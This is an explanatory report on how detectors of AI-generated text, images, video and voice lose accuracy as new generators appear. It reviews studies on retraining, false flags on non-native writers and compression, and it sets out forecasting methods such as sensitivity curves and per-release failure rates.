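Pangram retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4, the successor to that version, flagged two of 20,100 old web pages. It caught 71% of machine text in languages other than English, compared with 36% for the open detector the study mainly used. Neither result shows whether the update fixed the problem with Muse-Glimmer.

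### Learning from unlabelled text

Updating a detector takes time because developers have to get access to the new model, produce mirrors and retrain the detector. Ren and colleagues tried to speed this up by updating it with the incoming texts, without knowing which are synthetic.

Their main method starts with a set of known human texts and a large set of new submissions. It trains a classifier to label all the known human texts as human, but as few of the submissions as possible. Most human submissions resemble the known human texts, so the classifier has to label them human too. Synthetic submissions resemble one another more than they resemble the human texts, so the classifier can separate them. In effect, the detector learns a new model's patterns because they recur across the submissions.

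Adapting detectors with unlabelled text from the model under test worked well on abstracts. An ordinary detector trained on text from Llama 3.3 recognised 55% of the text by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The adapted detectors did about as well as a detector trained on labelled examples from the model under test, and sometimes better. Deliberately rewriting synthetic text also lowers the detection rates of ordinary detectors, and adaptation recovered much of that loss.

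The method needs many submissions, so a journal or a large platform could use it but a teacher with one essay could not. It also assumes that the people who write the submissions write like those whose text is in the reference set. If a journal started to receive papers from a new field, the classifier might mistake the unfamiliar human writing for the output of a new model.

Human writing also changes over time. To measure how this affects detectors, Ren and colleagues imagined that language models had spread in 2010, leaving developers with no reliable human text from later years. They trained a detector on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on single sentences from abstracts published up to 2020, all certainly written by humans. It wrongly flagged 14% of sentences from 2010 and 27% from 2020. Even the 14% is far from the near-perfect separation they report for their other single-sentence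 tests.

Researchers who estimate how much of a field's text is AI-generated face the same problem. Ren and colleagues applied a widely used method based on word frequencies to the same human abstracts. It estimated that 2.3% of sentences from 2010 and 15.1% from 2020 were AI-generated, when the true figure was about zero in both years.

Adapting the detector can help if it uses known synthetic text as the fixed reference instead of old human text. With that reference, the detector wrongly flagged a steady 10% or so of human sentences from 2010 to 2020, but it also became worse at catching synthetic ones. On abstracts from 2025, Pangram's estimate of AI use was close to the adapted detector's, so its large and varied training set seems to have protected it from this kind of drift so far. Text from before 2022 is now almost five years old, about half the period in the experiment, and the writing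 of people who read a lot of AI text may change faster than the writing in the experiment's abstracts did.

### Is newer text harder to detect?

Detectors could go on suddenly failing and being repaired indefinitely without detection becoming harder in the long run. Detection would be truly declining if each new model were harder to detect than the last, even for a detector trained extensively on that model's text.

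The best results for commercial detectors come from an audit at the University of Chicago in August 2025. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages written by people before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four models generate matching passages. The table gives results at a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Synthetic passages missed, depending on the model |
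|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| Open RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The open detector, trained on text from a 2019 model, was useless because it flagged almost everything. OriginalityAI's miss rate fell to 4.5% or less when the researchers chose the best threshold for each type of text, but its customers would need labelled examples to do the same.

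This audit is compatible with the sharp drops in detection on scientific abstracts because it ended just before GPT-5, the model at which detection broke down. Its newest generators were GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It shows how well commercial detectors can do on everyday writing by models that had been available for a while. Jabarian and Imas didn't expect their results to last, and recommended regular public audits similar to the stress tests that regulators give banks.

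Tolstykh and colleagues looked directly at whether a generator's release date affects detection. Their detectors had to mark the synthetic parts of mixed texts, and one detector's F1 rose by 0.11 for each year later that a generator was released. The researchers warn against concluding that newer text is easier to detect. The oldest generators were also small models that the training data hardly covered, which probably explains the trend. They found no sign that release date itself mattered, but they could not isolate its effect because no set of generators differed only in age.

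They also trained a detector without text from any of one developer's models, then tested it on one of those models. For each of the three developers they tried, F1 fell by less than 0.015 or rose slightly. This matches the results for ordinary releases in the abstracts experiment, but the OpenAI models in the collection seem to end before GPT-5, so it probably includes no break as sharp as the one at GPT-5.

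The evidence that newer synthetic text is harder to detect comes from a different kind of detector, a general-purpose model asked whether a text is human or synthetic. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write 1,000 texts each, then had every model judge all 15,000 of these and 1,000 human texts. The three middle columns give the share of synthetic texts missed.

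| Models used as detectors | Text by models from 2023 and early 2024 | Text by models from 2024–25 | Text by models from 2026 | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The oldest models were hardly better than chance, because they labeled almost everything as human. The 2026 models were good at the task, and the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 99.2% of the time. Hao's description of language models as a highly unreliable way to detect AI essays was true of older models but is out of date for the best current ones. Models were not generally better at detecting their own text, and Gemini did worse on its own than on text by other 2026 models.

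The 2026 models missed about twice as much text by their own generation as by earlier ones. Every generator received the same prompts and the human texts stayed the same, so this is fairly good evidence that newer text looks more human to a judge with no special training. Improvements in detection more than offset this effect, and the 2026 models missed far less of the newest text than older models missed of any text. Their average performance is still too weak for screening. If 1% of texts came from 2026 models, only about 20% of the texts they flagged would be synthetic. The human texts came from a public dataset that may have been in the newer models' training data, which could have made those texts easier for them to recognise.

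Text from newer models has barely become harder to detect for a detector trained on plenty of examples. When Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors had trained on a version's rewrites, they caught at least 97.4% of them for each of the 23 versions, from GPT-4 in 2023 to the latest models of August 2026. Scores this close to 100% could hide a gradual decline, which would be easier to see in a harder test. One such test used about an eighth of the training data and a prompt that only asked the model to improve the writer's clarity and coherence. The median detection rate fell to 75.9%, and the lowest rate for any version was 36.6%. With the same reduced amount of data, the median for the main experiment's full rewrites was 97.3%. Detection rates therefore depended more on how much of the text a model wrote and how many examples the detector had seen than on three years of progress in language models.

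### False flags on non-native writers

In a 2023 experiment, detectors wrongly flagged most essays by non-native English speakers, which led to calls to ban detectors. Hao objects that the experiment used a small set of essays, while later studies of a writing test used much larger sets and found no such bias.

Both results can be right. People who write in a second language may use more common words and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable. A detector that treats predictability as a sign of AI will flag their text more often. This would also explain why the false positive rate in the 2023 experiment fell sharply when ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary. A classifier trained on thousands of essays by non-native speakers can learn to recognize such writing as human. A testing company has those essays, along with fixed questions and supervised conditions, but most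 users of detectors don't.

A low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate for one group. If 5% of the texts used to set the threshold come from non-native writers, the detector could flag 15% of their texts and 0.26% of everyone else's and still have an overall false positive rate of 1%. According to Pudasaini and colleagues, Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, states a rate below 1% for whole documents. That figure alone can't rule out such a gap.

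Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 abstracts, but this is little reassurance for non-native scientists because all the abstracts had been through a journal's editing. Nakajima and Mizuno cite a 2026 study of non-native academic writing in which professional editing changed how often detectors flagged human text, so the false positive rate for submitted manuscripts could be different. To find out, developers would have to test each new version of a detector on unedited text by non-native writers and publish the false positive rate for that group separately.

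## Image, video and audio detectors and the release of new generators

Image, video and audio detectors, like text detectors, have to identify content from generators released after the detectors were trained. Resizing or compressing a picture can also remove the detail that a detector needs, a problem that text detectors hardly face because a copied sentence keeps every word.

### What the detectors look for

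Many image generators first produce a small, compressed version of a picture, which a decoder enlarges to full size. The decoder fills in new pixels by the same rules everywhere, so neighbouring pixels can be related more regularly than in a photograph. People can't see this regularity, but a program can measure it, for example by separating the picture into coarse and fine patterns and looking for one that repeats every few pixels. *AIGI-26* (2026), which presents a collection of test images from 26 recent generators, mentions detectors that use brightness gradients, the small differences between an image and a smoothed copy of it, and dependencies between pixels.

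A detector can come to rely heavily on the decoder. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested their company BitMind's detector on 21 image generators. Its AUROC was at least 0.999 on every generator they classed as having this kind of decoder, but only 0.856 on Hourglass, which generates pixels directly. There were exceptions: the detector also did very well on two older-style generators without such a decoder. Still, a new generator with a different architecture may get past a detector even if its output is no more realistic.

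Detectors of face deepfakes once looked for visible mistakes such as odd blinking or a seam around a swapped face, which newer tools have largely eliminated. Detectors can also check video for unnatural changes between frames, but single frames seem to contain most of the evidence. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, trained a network to sort webcam videos into real footage and three kinds of deepfake. It was 91% accurate when it judged frames separately and averaged the results. Adding a second network that tracked changes over time raised this to 94%. These deepfakes altered or animated a face, so movement may be more useful for detecting clips that a model generates from scratch. *VAE Rhythm* (2026), for example, looks for traces that decoding leaves over time.

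Some detectors check whether lip movements match the sound. Richings and colleagues expect this to become less useful, because newer deepfakes have smaller mismatches and because blurry footage hides them.

General-purpose AI models can instead judge whether the scene makes sense. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives the example of a fake picture of the Pope with a rainbow flag, which three specialised detectors missed and three general-purpose models caught. The reverse happened with a fake picture of Joe Biden in a plausible setting.

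### What compression and resizing remove

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones least precisely. Viewers hardly notice the loss, but the traces left by a generator's decoder are often in the fine patterns. Shrinking a picture removes these patterns more completely. A picture reduced from 1,024 pixels across to 128 can't preserve any pattern that repeated more often than every 16 original pixels.

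Miyachi and Uys report how this affects detectors on a benchmark of swapped faces. The figures are AUROCs, and those for the two older detectors, SBI and MAT, come from the benchmark's creators.

| Detector | Original images | After JPEG compression | Shrunk to 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 0.857 | 0.747 | 0.361 |
| MAT | 0.800 | 0.892 | 0.828 |
| BitMind | 0.936 | 0.855 | 0.799 |

SBI did well on the originals but worse than chance on the shrunken copies. BitMind's detector fell from first place to second. MAT improved, which was possible because it had probably been well below the limit for any detector. The AUROC of BitMind's detector rose to 0.996 on images sharpened by a face-enhancement program. That program is itself a generative network, so it probably added its own traces.

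Developers can prepare a detector for compression by training it on damaged copies of images. Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, compared several ways of doing this with four networks, and tested them on generators released after those in the training data. Average AUROC was 0.901 after training with one round of JPEG compression and harsh additional distortions, 0.923 with one round and milder distortions, and 0.933 with up to three rounds and the milder distortions. Repeated compression imitates what happens when people share a picture several times. Such training can only teach a detector to use evidence that survives compression.

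### How fast static detectors decline

Richings and colleagues measured the decline using two versions of a public collection of webcam videos. They estimate that the deepfake techniques in the second version were about six months newer. The two test sets had no people in common, and the exact tools differed.

| Training videos | Test videos | AUROC | Deepfakes caught | Real videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
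| Older | Older | 0.997 | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| Older | Newer | 0.902 | 64.2% | 4.2% |
| Newer | Newer | 0.998 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Newer | Older | 0.945 | 97.8% | 24.2% |

The older detector missed 36% of the newer deepfakes, compared with 1% of those from its own period. A detector trained on newer videos missed less than 1% of the newer deepfakes, so they still differed clearly from real footage.

This drop may overstate the effect of six months of ordinary progress. About half of the newer deepfakes were avatars, which software animates from a single still picture, and the older collection had none. The last row also shows that false positives can rise when the real videos come from a different collection, even if the deepfakes are old and easy to detect.

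Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, reached a much bleaker conclusion. They ran more than 600 simulations in which detectors received monthly updates over seven simulated years, using four small networks, eight updating methods and six datasets from 2018 to 2024. On datasets that had not yet come out in the simulation, average AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.57, depending on the network and method, where 0.5 is chance. They propose that each generator leaves its own signature, so what a detector learns from old generators doesn't transfer to new ones.

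Pellegrini and colleagues found far better transfer with a similar design. They ordered 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date and divided them into groups of four. At each step, they trained a detector on all the groups so far and tested it on the next one. Their best detector had an average AUROC of 0.974 on the next group. Two of these researchers work for IdentifAI, which sells detection, but the benchmark is public.

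The datasets are a likelier explanation for the difference than the small networks that Fontana and colleagues used. Network size isn't enough to explain it, because the smallest network in the other experiment still averaged 0.888, and 0.871 when each update used only the newest group. Fontana and colleagues' oldest dataset contains 620 face-swap videos, while the two newest contain whole pictures generated with early versions of Stable Diffusion. A detector that has learned to find swapped faces can't be expected to recognise a generated landscape. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that detectors don't transfer between different kinds of fake, but weak evidence that they fail on every new generator.

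An average over many releases can also hide a sudden failure, like the one GPT-5 caused for text detectors. Pellegrini and colleagues cite earlier work in which image detection fell sharply when generators changed architecture.

Some image detectors lose much more performance than others on new generators, even when they are trained on the same data. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares five such detectors. The best of them, FOX, had an average AUROC of 0.934 on 14 generators released after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v7. The published averages imply about 0.98 on the other 19 generators. The corresponding figures are 0.86 and 0.96 for DINO-MAC, and about 0.82 on both groups for SPAI.

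### Fake images that people actually shared

Researchers usually generate their own test images, but Chrysidis and colleagues collected images that had misled people on X. They used Community Notes, in which users add corrections to misleading posts. Their test set contained 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and the same number of real images that had circulated with false captions. They grouped the images by six-month period and did not update the detectors.

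| Detector | AI images caught, early 2023 | AI images caught, late 2025 | Real images flagged, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| BFree (specialised) | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general) | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general) | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

The false positive rates stayed fairly stable, so the detectors mostly got worse by missing more AI images. If RINE's false positive rate was 30.5% throughout, its d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.2, which is close to guessing. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) compares this kind of failure to an antivirus program missing malware that appeared after its last update. The detector still returns confident answers, and nobody notices the extra misses.

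GPT-5-mini, the most accurate of the six detectors in the test, would still be a poor screening tool. It caught 55% of the AI images and flagged 15% of the real ones. If one image in ten were AI-generated, only about 29% of those it flagged would be AI images.

The study could include an AI image only if a user noticed something wrong and wrote a note. The most convincing fakes may be missing, and if so, actual detection rates would be even lower. Chrysidis and colleagues assigned the labels using keywords from the notes and Gemma 3. Because Gemma 3 was also one of the models they tested, this could have favoured it slightly. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" image labels.

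### Does retraining work?

Miyachi and Uys tested three versions of BitMind's detectors on fixed sets of images and videos from recent generators. The earliest version's training data included nothing from those generators.

| Image detector | AUROC | Video detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | 0.842 | 7 November 2025 | 0.864 |
| 11 January 2026 | 0.891 | 29 January 2026 | 0.904 |
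| 15 April 2026 | 0.902 | 15 April 2026 | 0.936 |

The later versions had been trained on other output from the same generator families, so the test measures how well BitMind caught up with new generators, not whether it could anticipate them. The detectors' design may also have changed along with their training data. Miyachi and Uys evaluated a product their company sells, although they published their testing software.

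BitMind gets new training examples from an open competition. Some participants run generators and earn more if their output fools the current detectors. Others submit detectors. Whoever submits the best one in each round wins the whole prize, and that detector becomes the basis for BitMind's next version. In a further test, the April versions caught 92% of images and 80% of videos that participants had generated more than two months after those versions were finished. The test included no real images or videos, so it could not measure a false positive rate.

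Updating a detector doesn't have to take much computation. Fontana and colleagues' updates took about 1/155 of the computing time of full retraining, and their best updated detector reached an AUROC of 0.932 on all the datasets, compared with 0.960 after full retraining. Pellegrini and colleagues kept a shrinking sample of old images for each update, which reduced computation by more than half and lowered AUROC on the next generators by only about 0.009.

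Getting examples of new fakes may take longer than training on them, especially if the generator isn't publicly available. Richings and colleagues did best by updating their old detector when they had videos of only a few dozen people, but starting again from a general image network worked better with about 100 people or more. Updating was a particular disadvantage for avatars, which the old detector had never seen. With half of the new data, the updated detector reached an F1 of 0.62 on avatars, compared with 0.81 for the one trained from the general network.

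A company also has to notice when its detector needs an update. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found that detectors' stated probabilities are least reliable on the generators they recognise worst. For three detectors, the correlation between AUROC on a generator and the error in the probabilities was between −0.95 and −0.98. Once AUROC was taken into account, a generator's release date made no further difference. A score of "90% fake" may therefore mean very little for an unfamiliar generator. But scores also tended to be less decisive on such generators, and measuring this identified the generators with unreliable probabilities with an AUROC of 0.99. The measurement requires no labelled examples, so a company could use it to notice the problem before customers complain.

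### What an up-to-date detector still misses

BitMind's April 2026 detectors did extremely well on some public tests and poorly on others. The last column gives results at a 1% false positive rate.

| Test | AUROC | Synthetic items caught |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage, an older set of generated images | 0.9999 | 99.9% |
| Images from 21 generators | 0.991 | 95.8% |
| Images that circulated online in 2024 | 0.915 | 58.0% |
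| Videos that circulated online in 2024 | 0.822 | 23.6% |

The fakes in the last two tests were more than a year older than the detectors, so new generators can't explain the misses. Fakes that circulate online have usually been edited and compressed, and the real items vary much more than those in a laboratory collection. If 1% of videos were fake, only about 19% of the videos flagged by the video detector would be fake, even at this strict threshold.

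Detectors can also miss photographs that are only partly generated. When a program had filled in one area of a photograph, BitMind's detector caught only 41% to 53% of the results at the standard threshold, depending on which of four programs was used. It still ranked these images as more suspicious than most real photographs, with an AUROC of about 0.98. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also flag more real photographs.

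Retrained detectors for scientific abstracts caught at least 97% of each model's text at the same false positive rate. Richings and colleagues' retrained video detector was about as good, but only on webcam footage from one collection. On images and videos that people find online, a maintained detector already performs much worse.

### Can general-purpose models replace specialised detectors?

A company that uses a general-purpose AI model to judge images gets a new detector whenever the model's developer releases a new version. Kim and colleagues showed how quickly this can change the results. They tested 14 models in June 2026 and five new ones about four weeks later, using the face portraits that people had judged correctly 85% of the time. Each model first saw four labelled examples, as the people had, and then judged 198 portraits one at a time.

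Because the examples might affect the answers, Kim and colleagues repeated the test with five other sets of examples. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Observer | Original examples | Average over five other sets | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in their twenties | 88.5% | | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (June) | 87.1% | 84.4% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (June) | 87.1% | 83.6% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 92.8% | 92.1% | 3.1 |
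| Claude Fable 5 (July) | 88.6% | 91.9% | 3.4 |

Two of the July models were better than young adults, while none of the June models was. Claude Fable 5 did so despite a strong bias toward answering "AI", which lowered its score most in the run with the original examples. GPT-5.6 Sol had a moderate bias toward "real" (c = 0.44). In a small trial at its maximum reasoning effort, it scored 94.3% and labeled no real photographs as AI.

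On average, a model changed its answer at least once for 26% of the portraits over the six runs. Claude Fable 5 was the steadiest, at 11%. GPT-5.5's accuracy ranged from 72% to 89%, and even GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 84.5% with one set of examples. Some of this variation was random. GPT-5.5 changed 9% of its answers between two runs with identical instructions, almost as many as the 11% it changed between two runs with different examples. Relying on a single answer from such a model is therefore riskier than its average accuracy suggests.

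The models' explanations added little. When a model described a face as too smooth, its accuracy was 24 percentage points higher than usual if the face was synthetic and 78 points lower if it was real. The models seem to call a face smooth because they have decided that it is synthetic, so a moderator shouldn't treat the explanation as separate evidence.

The synthetic portraits date from July 2025, and the models improved for another year while the images stayed the same. The jump between June and July 2026 therefore shows when models overtook young adults on year-old fakes, but not whether they would do so on portraits from current generators. They might not, since Gemma 3 and Grok did worse on newer images from X, and 15 of the 19 models did worse on ChatGPT-4o's portraits than on Imagen 3's, just as people did. If models and people rely on some of the same flaws to spot fakes, both may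 get worse as those flaws disappear.

Some of the models may also have been trained on the answers, because the portraits have been online since August 2025 and a public data release identifies the synthetic ones. The photographs came from a well-known public collection. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the answers were in the training data. A fairer comparison would give people and models new portraits from a generator released after the models.

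### Video from current generators

Results for fully generated video vary even more than those for images. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) tested detectors on 11 generators, including OpenAI's Sora and Kuaishou's Kling. Two general video classifiers averaged AUROCs of only 0.52 and 0.56, and both scored 0.48 on Sora. BitMind's April 2026 video detector scored 0.936 on a test that included the newer Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.6 and Wan 2.6. The tests used different clips, but the gap is large enough to suggest that purpose-built detectors trained on recent data can still recognise much of this video.

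That doesn't make them reliable on a clip from a news event. A generator can extend a real frame into footage of something that never happened. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used nine generators to build a test this way. In one example, the model generates a rocket's lift-off from real footage of it on the launch pad. The result keeps much of the original's layout, lighting and camera style, so a detector can't succeed just by learning how real news footage usually looks. This makes such paired clips a much better test than generated scenes compared with unrelated real ones.

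### Synthetic voices

Voice detectors evolved from anti-spoofing systems, which protect voice-based identity checks from fake speech. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), their hardest problem is speech from a generation method that is new to them. This is true even if the method produces poor-quality speech, so a detector might miss a fake voice that a person would recognize.

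*VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight existing voice detectors, without retraining, on synthetic speech from recent generators in two languages, after realistic audio processing. The best had an equal error rate of 29%, meaning that at the threshold where its two error rates were equal, it missed 29% of synthetic clips and flagged 29% of real ones, for a balanced accuracy of 71%. Many of the others were close to chance or worse. Human listeners had a balanced accuracy of 64% on different clips, so using an outdated detector may be little better than listening.

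Good scores on older tests wouldn't have revealed this. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that the standard collections contained no speech from the latest generators of 2024 and 2025. Most research also used recordings of people reading in a neutral voice, while current generators can laugh, sigh and whisper. In addition, detectors usually analyse a complete recording, but someone on a suspicious phone call needs an answer while the caller is still talking.

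Reported results for commercial systems are much better. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one vendor's detector, cites an October 2026 ranking in which 13 systems scored above 95%. The company Podonos runs the benchmark and published several rankings during the year. Vendors could therefore update their detectors between rankings, so the scores are better evidence about maintained detectors than static ones. Vendors could also have tuned their systems to the benchmark.

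A stricter test would use voices from generators that the detector's developers know nothing about. The ImageCLEF 2026 contest, described in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), had teams test one another's detectors with synthetic voices, without disclosing in advance how they made them. It rewarded teams whose voices sounded good and evaded detection, as a fraudster would want. If commercial detectors scored above 95% under those conditions, on compressed telephone audio and at a fixed false positive rate, a bank would have good reason to use them.

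## Forecasting with curves, failure rates and backtests

The test results so far describe generators that already exist. Forecasting from them requires a different method for each of the four failures. People seem to get gradually worse at recognising synthetic images, so a curve can describe the decline. A static text detector often works well until a single release breaks it, so forecasts should estimate its failure rate. A maintained detector recovers after each update, so forecasts should estimate how long the recovery is delayed. Nobody can observe the best possible detector, so forecasts about it have to be indirect.

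### A curve for unaided people

A forecast for people should extrapolate their sensitivity (d′), not their accuracy. Accuracy has to level off at 50%, because people who can't see any difference stay there, but a straight line continues below it. Das reports that people recognised 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney and 54% of images from models released since 2025. If the two groups of models came out three years apart, a straight line through these figures reaches 50% about eight months after the recent models and 40% less than two years after that. If d′ halves at regular intervals instead, it approaches zero without crossing it, and accuracy levels off at 50%.

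For someone with no bias toward either answer, d′ is 2 × z(accuracy). This gives 1.11 for the early models and 0.20 for the recent ones, so:

halving time = years between the two groups × ln 2 / ln(1.11 / 0.20) ≈ years × 0.4

Midjourney's first versions date from 2022 and the recent models from 2025 or later, so the gap is probably 2.5 to 4 years, and people's d′ probably halves every 1.0 to 1.6 years. If the gap is three years, d′ halves every 1.2 years and would fall to 0.1, an accuracy of 52%, for generators released a little over a year after the recent ones.

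Two points can't show whether d′ halves at a steady rate, because a curve of this kind fits any two falling values exactly. The quiz by Roca and colleagues offers a rough check. Its participants had a d′ of about 0.6, which the curve reaches with generators from mid-2023. That is plausible, but the quiz mixed generators of different ages, and age was a poor guide to difficulty. The hardest images came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator, and participants misjudged 55% of them, according to PetaPixel. A curve based on release dates would have predicted that these images were easy.

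The no-bias assumption matters even more. Because 71% and 54% are true positive rates, the assumption implies that people wrongly flagged 29% of photographs in the first case and 46% in the second. Other false positive rates give very different forecasts, still with a three-year gap:

| Photographs wrongly flagged | d′, early models | d′, recent models | Halving time | Further time until d′ is 0.1 |
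|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29%, then 46% (no bias) | 1.11 | 0.20 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 46% both times | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 30% both times | 1.08 | 0.62 | 3.8 years | 10 years |
| 20% both times | 1.40 | 0.94 | 5.3 years | 17 years |
| 54% both times | 0.45 | 0 | None | Already reached |

The same two percentages are therefore compatible with people having already lost the ability and with their keeping some of it into the 2040s.

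The choice of test images can change the forecast just as much. If the recent images had been slightly easier and unbiased people had been right 62% of the time instead of 54%, the halving time would be 3.5 years and d′ would take another nine years to reach 0.1. Differences of this size are common. In two experiments that used generators from 2025, Pavão picked the most convincing images and found a d′ of 0.19, while Kim and Kim used more typical portraits and found 2.1. This difference is twice the whole decline that the curve extrapolates.

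Small sets of images also add random error. In Conjointly's *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?*, 71% of respondents recognised a photograph of a classroom as real, but only 35% recognised a generated classroom as synthetic. The survey used seven such pairs. If accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points from image to image, seven pairs give d′ a margin of error of almost 0.3, however many people take part. That is nearly as large as the entire decline in d′ across Conjointly's three surveys, from 0.33 to about zero.

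Any such curve also applies only to people like those who took the tests. In the face-training study that Yildirim describes, six blocks of practice nearly doubled participants' accuracy on one older generator. That gain was larger than the drop in accuracy caused by several years of progress in generators.

### How close to zero counts as chance

No experiment can show that d′ is exactly zero, so a forecast that people will reach chance needs a tolerance. For example, forecasters could count people as at chance if d′ is between −0.1 and 0.1, which corresponds to 48% to 52% accuracy for an unbiased observer. The range has a lower limit because people who consistently mistake synthetic faces for real ones do perceive a difference.

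A test then has to be large enough for its whole margin of error to fit inside that range. When half the items are synthetic and people are close to chance:

standard error of d′ ≈ √(2π / number of judgements)

If the true d′ is zero, about 5,400 independent judgements give an 80% chance that a 90% confidence interval will fit within the chosen margin around zero. A survey of 50 people judging 12 images each has a standard error of 0.10 in d′, which is too large to settle the question. It could find an accuracy of exactly 50% when the true accuracy was 54%.

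But judgements of the same image aren't independent. With the same 10 points of variation between images, a test would need at least 215 images even if millions of people took part. About 400 images and 12,000 judgements would be enough. Conjointly's 2025 survey collected 3,612 judgements on 12 images, so its result of almost exactly zero is compatible with a modest ability to recognise other images from the same generator.

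Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the number of judgements and images needed and makes the forecast date one halving time later.

### Failure rates for static detectors

Text detectors trained on a vendor's past models usually still work on the next one. In Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, they collapsed at two of 20 releases, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. The simplest model of this record gives every release the same probability q of breaking the detector:

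chance that the detector still works after n releases = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 10%, the detector has a 50% chance of failing within 6.6 releases. The 14 OpenAI versions in the experiment came out over 36 months, one every 2.8 months on average, so 6.6 releases take about 1.5 years. Counting the three versions that came out on the same day as one release gives 1.6 years.

Two collapses are very little evidence, and the 95% confidence interval for q runs from 1.2% to 32%. At OpenAI's pace:

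| Failure rate per release | Still working after one year | Still working after two years | Even odds of failure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 95% | 90% | 13 years |
| 10% | 64% | 40% | 1.5 years |
| 32% | 19% | 4% | 5 months |

A detector that must recognise models from all three vendors in the experiment faces a new release every 1.7 months. If each release has a 10% chance of defeating the detector, the chance that it has failed would reach 50% in just under a year.

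The 10% may be too low for a detector that is never updated. It comes from detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno had trained on all of a vendor's earlier versions, so it describes only the first release after the last update. They also tested 104 pairs of versions from the same vendor, training a detector on one version and testing it on the other. In 47 pairs, a detector trained on the earlier version caught fewer than half of the later version's rewrites. With a 10% failure rate per release and no recovery, we would expect about 35. But 48 of the 104 pairs include one version from before GPT-5 and one from GPT-5 or later, so that single break could account for nearly all the failures.

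Releases probably don't all carry the same risk either. Both collapses came with the first model of a new generation or family. Two other major changes, Alibaba's move to Qwen3 and Meta's to Llama 4, caused no collapse, and neither did any of the other 16 releases. The failure rate might be about 50% for major changes and close to zero for minor updates, although it's easy to make this distinction after seeing which releases caused collapses.

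Whether a detector catches a model's text also seems to depend more on the model's generation than on the company that made it. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from about the same time. One trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-5.4. If several vendors release new generations at about the same time, a detector's failures will cluster. The forecasting model above treats each release as independent, so it would underestimate how bad the worst months are.

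Vocabulary can improve the forecast for a particular release. The two releases that caused detectors to fail were the two whose vocabulary differed most from that of the same vendor's earlier versions. If these differences were unrelated to detector failure, the chance of this match would be 1 in 190.

A developer could make it a rule to re-test the detector whenever the distance between a new model's vocabulary and its predecessors' is larger than for any earlier release the detector coped with. This rule would have given a warning at both collapses. If the other 18 distances had come in random order, it would also have given three or four false alarms, mostly among the first few releases. Those would be acceptable, because a false alarm leads to only one extra test, while a missed collapse can leave synthetic text undetected for months. Nakajima and Mizuno note that other measures of distance,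 based on a language model's numerical representation of each text, also track how well detection transfers. All these warnings arrive with the new model, so developers can use them to speed up a repair but not to predict next year's failures.

A failure rate suits detectors that fail suddenly, but a curve may fit better for those that lose performance gradually. Miyachi and Uys tested a November 2025 image detector on images from generators absent from its training data. Its AUROC was 0.842, much lower than on familiar images but well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

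### The delay before an update

A maintained detector is at its weakest between the release of a new model and the next update. How much synthetic content it misses overall depends on how much of that content comes from the new model:

share missed = u × (miss rate on new models) + (1 − u) × (miss rate on known models)

Here u is the share of synthetic content that comes from models the detector hasn't yet learned to recognise. In Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, detectors typically missed 0.7% of text from models they had trained on, 4.6% of text from a new model that caused no collapse, and about 85% of text from one that did. If half of all synthetic text came from the newest model (u = 0.5), a detector with these miss rates would miss 2.7% of all synthetic text after an ordinary release and 43% after a collapse.

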